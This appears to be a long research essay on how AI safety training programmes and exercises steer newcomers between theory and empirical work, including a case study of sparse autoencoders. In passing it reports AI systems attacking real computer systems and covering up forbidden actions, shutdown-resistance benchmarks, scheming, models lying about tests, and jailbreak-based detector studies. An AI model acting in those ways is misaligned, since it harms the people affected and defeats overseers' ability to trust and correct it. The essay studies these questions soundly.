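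The result depends partly on how organisations are classified. McAleese puts the four people at ARC in a separate category for theoretical research. He counts Timaeus and Simplex as interpretability, but both develop mathematical theories of neural networks, and the Iliad Intensive teaches some of this mathematics. If Timaeus and Simplex were counted as theory too, that category would have 22 people and interpretability would have 112.

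The list also leaves out most independent researchers, including those who left MIRI, and some of its figures are far off. McAleese listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at 18. Errors this large could easily double the figure for agent foundations, but they wouldn't bring it close to the figure for interpretability.

SPAR is a remote mentoring programme that people can do part-time. Its 137 projects for spring 2026 included many on policy and biosecurity. Thirty were tagged "evaluations" and 25 "interpretability", with some overlap. Only about three were mainly about mathematical theory. Joar Skalse proposed two of these, one to define mathematically how "agentic" a reward function is and another to find guarantees for systems trained on a reward function that leaves out something people care about. The third was an attempt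 to build a learning agent that uses infra-Bayesianism.

Mentors propose these projects, so the list shows what mentors offer rather than what newcomers want. Even Thornley, a philosopher, offered an empirical project. He and a colleague planned a benchmark to test whether language models let people shut them down.

### Do newcomers want to do theory?

ARENA 8.0 received 571 applications for about 30 places, while the first Iliad Intensive received 40 and accepted 16. ARENA had about 14 times as many applicants and accepted roughly 5 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent at Iliad.

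These figures are a poor measure of how many people want to do theory. Iliad's course was new and had no graduates to recommend it, while ARENA had run seven times before and advertised through its own mailing list and 80,000 Hours' job board. ARENA's applications had also grown by about half since the previous run, which drew about 370, and interest in its subjects is unlikely to have grown that much between the two runs.

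Iliad's emphasis on mathematical expertise also ruled out many programmers who could apply to ARENA. Some new programmes attract plenty of applicants. Kumar's Moonshot Alignment Program, which offered tracks in agent foundations, had no well-known exercises but attracted 298 applicants in its first run.

MATS provides a fairer comparison because people applied to the same programme at the same time and could tick as many research tracks as they liked. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 ticked the empirical track and 687 ticked theory. The empirical track was about two and a half times as popular, a much smaller gap than the one between ARENA and Iliad.

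Ticking a box takes little effort, and at least 167 people ticked both. The theory track is also broader than agent foundations, since MATS includes AI welfare and the theory of interpretability in it. Even so, 31 per cent of applicants expressed interest in theory, while about 1 per cent of the people in McAleese's count worked in agent foundations. More people might have ticked theory if it had better exercises, but a shortage of interest can't explain most of that difference.

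Thirty-six of the people who ticked theory (5.2 per cent) got an offer, compared with 6.4 per cent of those who ticked the empirical track. At least 17 of the 36 had ticked both, so some may have ended up on empirical projects.

### Are there enough jobs?

MATS made offers to 36 people interested in theory in a single cohort, whereas McAleese could find only eight people employed at active agent foundations organisations. Many of the 36 probably wanted to do something else, but even a few new researchers each year would struggle to find jobs. Kosoy, for example, failed to raise money for a third researcher. More exercises would increase the number of qualified applicants without creating jobs for them.

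Funding for AI safety is also concentrated. Among the conference papers, 120 acknowledged Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), while 10 acknowledged the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most common philanthropic funder. The views of a funder this large about which research is promising could affect the field more than any set of exercises. But these papers come from machine learning conferences, so they may not reflect how theorists are funded.

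Experienced researchers have had trouble finding funding too. In August 2024, Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for over a month. He had spent much of his research time that year dealing with MIRI's decision about the team and then looking for grants and jobs. He hadn't found funding, and asked readers to support his work through Patreon. Demski had helped write *Embedded Agency*, so a lack of exercises hardly explains his difficulty.

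### Why did MIRI part with its agent foundations team?

According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI focused its research on agent foundations from 2013, but shifted its main effort to engineering-heavy alignment research between 2017 and 2020. Garrabrant published his fixed-point exercises in the middle of that period. MIRI later made policy and communications its priority.

In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) explained the latest change by writing that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

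Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had supported the team from the start, but AI was advancing quickly and they increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways.

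None of these reasons concerns training. MIRI had spent years running workshops and summer programmes to bring in researchers, yet by McAleese's estimate the team still had only about ten people. This weakens the argument that better exercises would have brought in more researchers, who might have made faster progress and left Soares and Yudkowsky less pessimistic.

The decision puzzled at least one reader of MIRI's newsletter, who asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause in AI development, wouldn't sponsor research on the problems people would need to solve during the pause. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* suggested that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed.

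### Is theory too slow?

People who expect advanced AI soon have a reason to avoid subjects that take a long time to learn. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists when leaders of the main AI companies expected to fully automate AI research, and the dates range from mid-2027 to 2035. For someone who expects this within two years, a year of mathematics would take up half the remaining time, whereas ARENA lasts five weeks. Good exercises might shorten that year, so short timelines and a lack of exercises could reinforce each other.

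Researchers can also now experiment on systems like the ones they worry about, which MIRI couldn't do in 2013. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of all papers at the three conferences in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Until 2022, the largest safety subject was adversarial robustness, making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, as chatbots were becoming popular. ARENA was getting started around the same time, so the timing fits both explanations.

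Another reason to prefer experiments is a belief that theory doesn't work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes this criticism of Christiano's mathematical research at ARC. It argues that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", so progress in aligning deep learning systems will probably come the same way. MATS gives the opposite argument for its theory track, saying that today's empirical methods may never settle some of the hardest questions about agency and trust. Someone who accepts the argument against theory would choose experiments even if they had done every exercise in agent foundations.

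In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) blames the way the field rewards progress. He imagines two newcomers who each have a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most researchers will end up working on easier problems, whether or not those problems matter most.

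Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from a hard problem when they can't see where to start. Exercises might help by giving people methods to try. But he has tried to train newcomers and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would rather recruit people with about the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc.

Wentworth's account is plausible, but it rests on imagined cases and his own experience. One reviewer objected that he got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS fellows, and thought that much of the behaviour he criticises is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on. Another reviewer found his description of flinching insightful.

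### Do exercises follow popularity?

Popularity may instead lead to more exercises, because a popular subject has more people who can write them and more people who want them. Evaluations are a good test because we know roughly when the organisations and the exercises appeared. The subject became one of the largest in the field without good exercises. All 100 evaluations staff in McAleese's count worked at METR, Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute, which he dates to 2023. ARENA added its evaluations week in 2024, and in 2026 participants still complained that its exercises were less polished than those in other weeks.

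For interpretability, it is less clear whether the exercises or the growth in research came first. Anthropic, with 40 of the 122 staff, was founded in 2021, before either MLAB or ARENA. But 65 of the 122 worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, when new recruits had good exercises to learn from. By the winter of 2023–24, interpretability featured in 52 per cent of fellows' presentations at MATS. Exercises may have helped a popular subject to grow faster.

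ARENA changes its curriculum to keep up with research. Its 2026 participants most often asked for more material on working with coding agents, finding weaknesses in AI systems, supervising systems that are hard for people to check, and AI control. One participant asked whether ARENA should spend less time on interpretability now that the industry's priorities were changing. If ARENA follows these suggestions, it will write exercises for subjects that are already popular.

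Good exercises don't keep researchers in a subject when its results are disappointing. ARENA teaches sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal state into parts that people can interpret. Arb Research's list for 2025 includes an update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results with the method and made it a lower priority.

### What would separate the explanations?

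The simplest way to find out would be to ask people why they chose their subject, but surveys from the main training programmes mostly cover other things. Eighteen of ARENA 8.0's 26 participants said their career goals had changed at least partly during the course, but the figures don't show which subjects they moved towards or why.

In a 2025 survey of former MATS fellows, 32 said the programme improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it strengthened their CV, 24 that it gave them professional connections, and 21 that it gave them a mentor's reference. This suggests that credentials help people's careers, but not that they determine which research people do. Engaged and successful fellows were also more likely to reply.

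Tracking the Iliad Intensive's graduates would be more informative, because they have done the kind of exercises that theory used to lack, and each explanation predicts something different about them.

| Main obstacle | What graduates would do |
|---|---|
| Too few exercises | Stay in theory more often than similar people who missed the course |
| Too few jobs | Look for work in theory, then take empirical jobs |
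| Too little progress | Start projects in theory and leave when they get stuck |
| Too little time | Stay in theory mainly if they expect advanced AI to take many years |

Iliad could test whether its course steers people towards theory by comparing graduates with applicants who only just missed a place. Counting the graduates who stay in theory wouldn't be enough, since people who apply to a mathematical course probably like theory already. The comparison would need more than one cohort. Suppose 12 of 16 graduates went into theory, compared with 6 of 16 applicants who just missed a place. Even if the course had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 7 per cent of the time. Iliad scheduled six courses for 2026, so it could soon have data on about 100 graduates.

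Iliad would also have to ask both groups what they would do if they had funding. If exercises made people want to do theory but nobody would pay them to, someone who only counted their jobs would wrongly conclude that the exercises had failed.

MATS could run a better test with the applicants who tick both the theory and empirical tracks. It could give a random half of them a week of theory exercises with solutions and the other half a week of reading on the same subjects, then ask everyone to choose a track. If the two groups made similar choices, a lack of exercises probably isn't why people leave theory at that stage.

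## Would a standard set of exercises help or harm a field without agreed foundations?

If exercises influence which subject people choose, they may also influence how people think about it. Suppose an exercise asks for the best policy for an agent with a given reward function. Learners practise finding the policy, but not questioning whether a reward function is a good way to describe the system. Taking the description for granted does little harm in mechanics, because physicists have good reasons to describe a pendulum in terms of force and mass. In a field that may still be using the wrong concepts, a popular set of exercises could pass them on to newcomers.

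### Ngo's case against borrowed concepts

Four years after he published his list of exercises, Ngo argued in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) that alignment researchers had put too much effort into making their ideas acceptable to machine learning researchers. He uses *ontology* to mean the set of concepts that researchers in a field think with.

Machine learning researchers used to specify a system's goals by writing a reward function. Under that approach, it made little sense to give a system an instruction in ordinary English, as people now do every day. *Situational awareness*, a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, didn't fit either. Ngo thinks alignment researchers' concepts were eventually adopted because they described language models better. Until then, translating them for sceptics took a lot of work and achieved little. He counts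 one of his own papers among those translations and now values it much less.

Ngo also thinks the translations sometimes confused people. One example is *goal misgeneralisation*, the term for a system that stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a robot gets a reward for reaching a green door, which is always on the left during training. We then move the door to the right, and the robot still goes left. "Go left" and "go to the green door" would have earned exactly the same rewards in training, yet the term implies that the robot learned the wrong one. Ngo objects that nobody has properly defined correct generalisation, so it is misleading to describe the problem as a departure from it.

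If a course gave learners ten descriptions of robots and asked which ones showed goal misgeneralisation, they would soon get good at applying the term, and a full score would make them less likely to question it.

Some readers of *Alignment research exercises* had a similar worry about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book distinguishes minds that are superhuman because they are fast, combine many smaller minds, or think better. One reader suspected the book had done more harm than good by introducing distinctions that were then "hard to think around". Another wanted to develop new concepts but kept absorbing assumptions from people who took words like "reward" and "objective" for granted. Working alone avoided this but was slow and gave little feedback.

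These are personal impressions, and nobody has compared people who learned the standard concepts early with people who learned them late. Ngo's evidence is also mostly his own judgement of past research. He is less sure about one of his examples, Owain Evans's work on "out-of-context reasoning", because framing the idea in machine learning terms seems to have led to interesting experiments. He also thinks machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise. Still, he concludes that real progress comes from developing a different ontology until it can replace the old one, and that new ideas need some protection from machine learning's standards early on.

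### Objections to waiting for better concepts

In the comments under *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, leogao agreed with Ngo that OpenAI's research on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones hadn't worked out. That research had deliberately framed alignment in machine learning terms so that more people could contribute. But one of the new ontologies that Ngo admires, which explains a language model's behaviour by the character, or persona, it has taken on, looked to leogao like a collection of unfalsifiable stories. Somebody defended the idea by replying that it had probably helped to guide Evans's experiments. Since this defence relies on empirical results, even people who favour new concepts may need some way to check them.

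Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, objected to Ngo's claim that the concept of scheming is too vague. An AI system schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. Ngo had complained elsewhere that people treat scheming as a yes-or-no matter, and hoped for a scientific theory of honesty and deception. Schoen hadn't seen researchers treat scheming that way, pointed to people who were refining the concept, and thought it unrealistic to delay experiments until a science of honesty existed. This seems right for many experiments. A researcher doesn't need a general theory of honesty to count how often a model lies about having run a test.

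People who follow Ngo's advice also have no way to check their answers. One commenter was trying to build a new ontology but couldn't tell whether the attempt was succeeding, and didn't expect anyone else to know either. Another wanted to apply ideas from embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on a body and its surroundings. People with the technical skill to help found these ideas foreign, and people who understood the ideas lacked the technical training. The commenter said this had stopped projects, and asked for resources that might help. A few worked problems in the new terms would be one such resource, so exercises could help spread unfamiliar concepts as well as familiar ones.

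### The case for experiments

Exercises can also help a field whose members disagree. Two people who attempt the same problem can compare answers and look for the step where their reasoning diverges. Someone who has never had an answer marked wrong has little reason to doubt their own judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell whether to trust it.

Defenders of empirical work argue that the field is right to lean towards experiments. Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in 2016, which *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits. Christiano thought people might build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Nobody would know how to align such a system, and building it wouldn't necessarily teach them how. So he thought researchers should prioritize this case, and he rejected the claim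 that they could do nothing useful until they knew more about powerful AI.

The prediction has held up well, as Ngo accepts in *What just happened?*, another post from 2026. That makes experiments on today's systems more relevant. Experiments can also show that a researcher's taste is wrong. A clever person can defend a mistaken concept for years, but when a method loses to a simpler one on a test its supporters chose, the result is harder to explain away.

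The work is also urgent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Researchers need to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers increasingly have to look inside them. leogao argued that how well aligned today's models are matters directly if they soon help to build their successors.

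On this view, exercises with fast feedback teach newcomers to expect their ideas to be tested, and the popularity of such exercises is a good sign. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a similar standard for its research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on particular safety problems and measuring progress empirically.

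Ngo replies that Christiano's research strategy failed even though his prediction came true. Safety researchers' work on training models from human feedback contributed to ChatGPT, which sped up AI development. Ngo also thinks Christiano treated aligning ordinary AI systems as an alternative to understanding intelligence. This left out a third option, in which people build an AI system without understanding intelligence, then use an understanding of intelligence to align it. That option is now Ngo's main reason for supporting agent foundations. A standard exercise that offers two options could do the same kind of damage, because learners would get better at choosing between them and might never look for a third.

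### What happened with sparse autoencoders

When a subject has good exercises but mistaken assumptions, the exercises should spread the mistake if Ngo is right, but somebody should find it fairly quickly if the defenders of experiments are right. Sparse autoencoders, which ARENA teaches, are a good test of the two arguments.

A network's activity at one layer is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers found that single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model trained to separate these concepts. It learns a dictionary of features, each a direction in the space of possible activity, and describes the network's activity at any moment as a sum of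 a few features.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could describe the activity exactly as 3a + 4b or as 5c. A common training method penalises the total strength of the features, which is 7 for the first description and 5 for the second, so it favours 5c. Researchers hoped such short descriptions would pick out the concepts the network actually uses.

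In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features were useful for detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals, and some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data.

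They expected the features to help most on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. But the best detector was a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, and it was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used only one feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

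The features did help the team notice that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. The team fixed this before running the comparison, which may have made the linear probe look better. Even so, they speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. They didn't consider their own result decisive, but other groups had also reported disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match the autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns in data.

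McDougall and Nanda had written exercises on the method, and they still co-authored Smith's paper reporting unfavorable findings about it. ARENA still teaches the method, but its newer exercises on models that reason step by step cover one of the subjects Smith and colleagues planned to turn to. McDougall worked on both, so the overlap is probably not a coincidence.

### A mistake that the usual checks missed

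The usual ways of scoring sparse autoencoders had hidden some of their weaknesses. In the two-number example, a dictionary containing only a and b could still describe every possible activity exactly. If c were the direction the network used, the autoencoder would get a perfect reconstruction score without finding c.

Something similar happens with larger dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs they tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

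Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had warned about another misleading score. Replacing a model's activity at a single layer with an autoencoder's copy usually leaves the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often made this damage look minor by comparing it with the effect of setting the layer's activity to zero, which is so destructive that almost any copy would look good beside it. Suppose a model's loss is 3, rises to 10 when the layer is zeroed, and is 3.35 with the autoencoder's copy. The copy is said to have "recovered" 95 per cent of the loss, because it avoids 6.65 of the 7 points that zeroing adds.

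An exercise's unit tests wouldn't catch either problem. A learner could write a correct autoencoder, get the expected scores and pass every test, because the tests check the code and not the reason for using it.

The idea of superposition may rest partly on a mistake. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a group of neurons in an image network where a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve, and this became a standard example of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that they misread it and that no later neuron retrieves the car feature. He knows of no second published example with the right structure.

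He retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function in each direction they can respond, and that 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

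Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but Cammarata is one of its co-authors. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of the work to carry over to the leading companies' models, but points out that outsiders can't confirm this while those models' designs are secret. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, considers the turn against sparse autoencoders an overcorrection.

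If Cammarata is right, both sides of the argument about exercises have a point, because precise examples don't prevent a field from making mistakes but do make the mistakes easier to find. A misread example would then have shaped how a field thought for years, even though the field had public models, open code and plenty of exercises, as Ngo's argument would predict. But the example was specific enough for Cammarata to check, and Smith's team could test the method on a task with a clear score. Nobody could have done either with a vague claim that networks mix up their concepts. The coherence argument also contained a mistake that lasted for years, and Thornley could identify it because the theorems stated their assumptions exactly.

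### Exercises that question their own concepts

Course authors could reduce the risk by asking learners to compare rival definitions. Consider the robot again, and two possible definitions of goal misgeneralisation:

- The robot does something in a new situation that its designers didn't want.
- The robot does something in a new situation that would have earned a low reward in training.

Suppose a bug in the program rewards the robot for reaching the left wall, although the designers wanted it to reach the green door. They move the door to the right, and the robot goes left. The robot has misgeneralised under the definition based on what the designers wanted, but not under the one based on reward, because it would still have been rewarded. A learner can check both answers and then see why the difference matters. Training the robot in more varied rooms would not fix the bug, because going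 left would earn the reward in every room.

*Alignment research exercises* already includes tasks of this sort. Learners evaluate one paper's measure of how modular a neural network is and suggest other measures, or describe what the world would be like if the circuits hypothesis, a central idea in interpretability, were false. The reader who complained about *Superintelligence* especially liked questions that asked for alternative ways to specify a problem. Such questions are harder to mark than the robot exercise because an author can't list every good alternative in advance.

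Exercises in finding flaws are easier to mark if the author has planted the flaw. Learners could look for a dictionary that reconstructs everything without containing the true feature, or explain why "95 per cent of the loss recovered" is less impressive than it sounds. Adding a rival method would be even simpler. After training a sparse autoencoder, learners could build a detector from its features, train a linear probe on the same data, and report which works better on new prompts. This takes little extra code, and the result may count against the method the rest of the notebook teaches.

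For questions that are still open, an answer key could record the disagreement. On the coherence argument, it could mark as correct that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes complete preferences, and mark as disputed whether advanced AI systems would close the gaps in their own preferences. It would also list the people on each side and the evidence that might change their minds. The key would need a date and someone to maintain it, since one written in 2024 would probably have presented superposition as much better established than it looks now. Its author would also have to leave out some objections, because a beginner who finds one beside every answer can't tell a serious dispute from a minor one.

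Different ontologies can also lead to different predictions, which learners could use to compare them. Suppose developers train a chatbot to write code with hidden security flaws. Someone who thinks of training as teaching particular habits might expect the chatbot to write bad code and otherwise behave as before. Someone who thinks of it as selecting a persona might expect the chatbot to act like an untrustworthy character in other conversations too. Learners could write down both predictions before looking up the experiment by Evans and his colleagues, in which some models did start to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.
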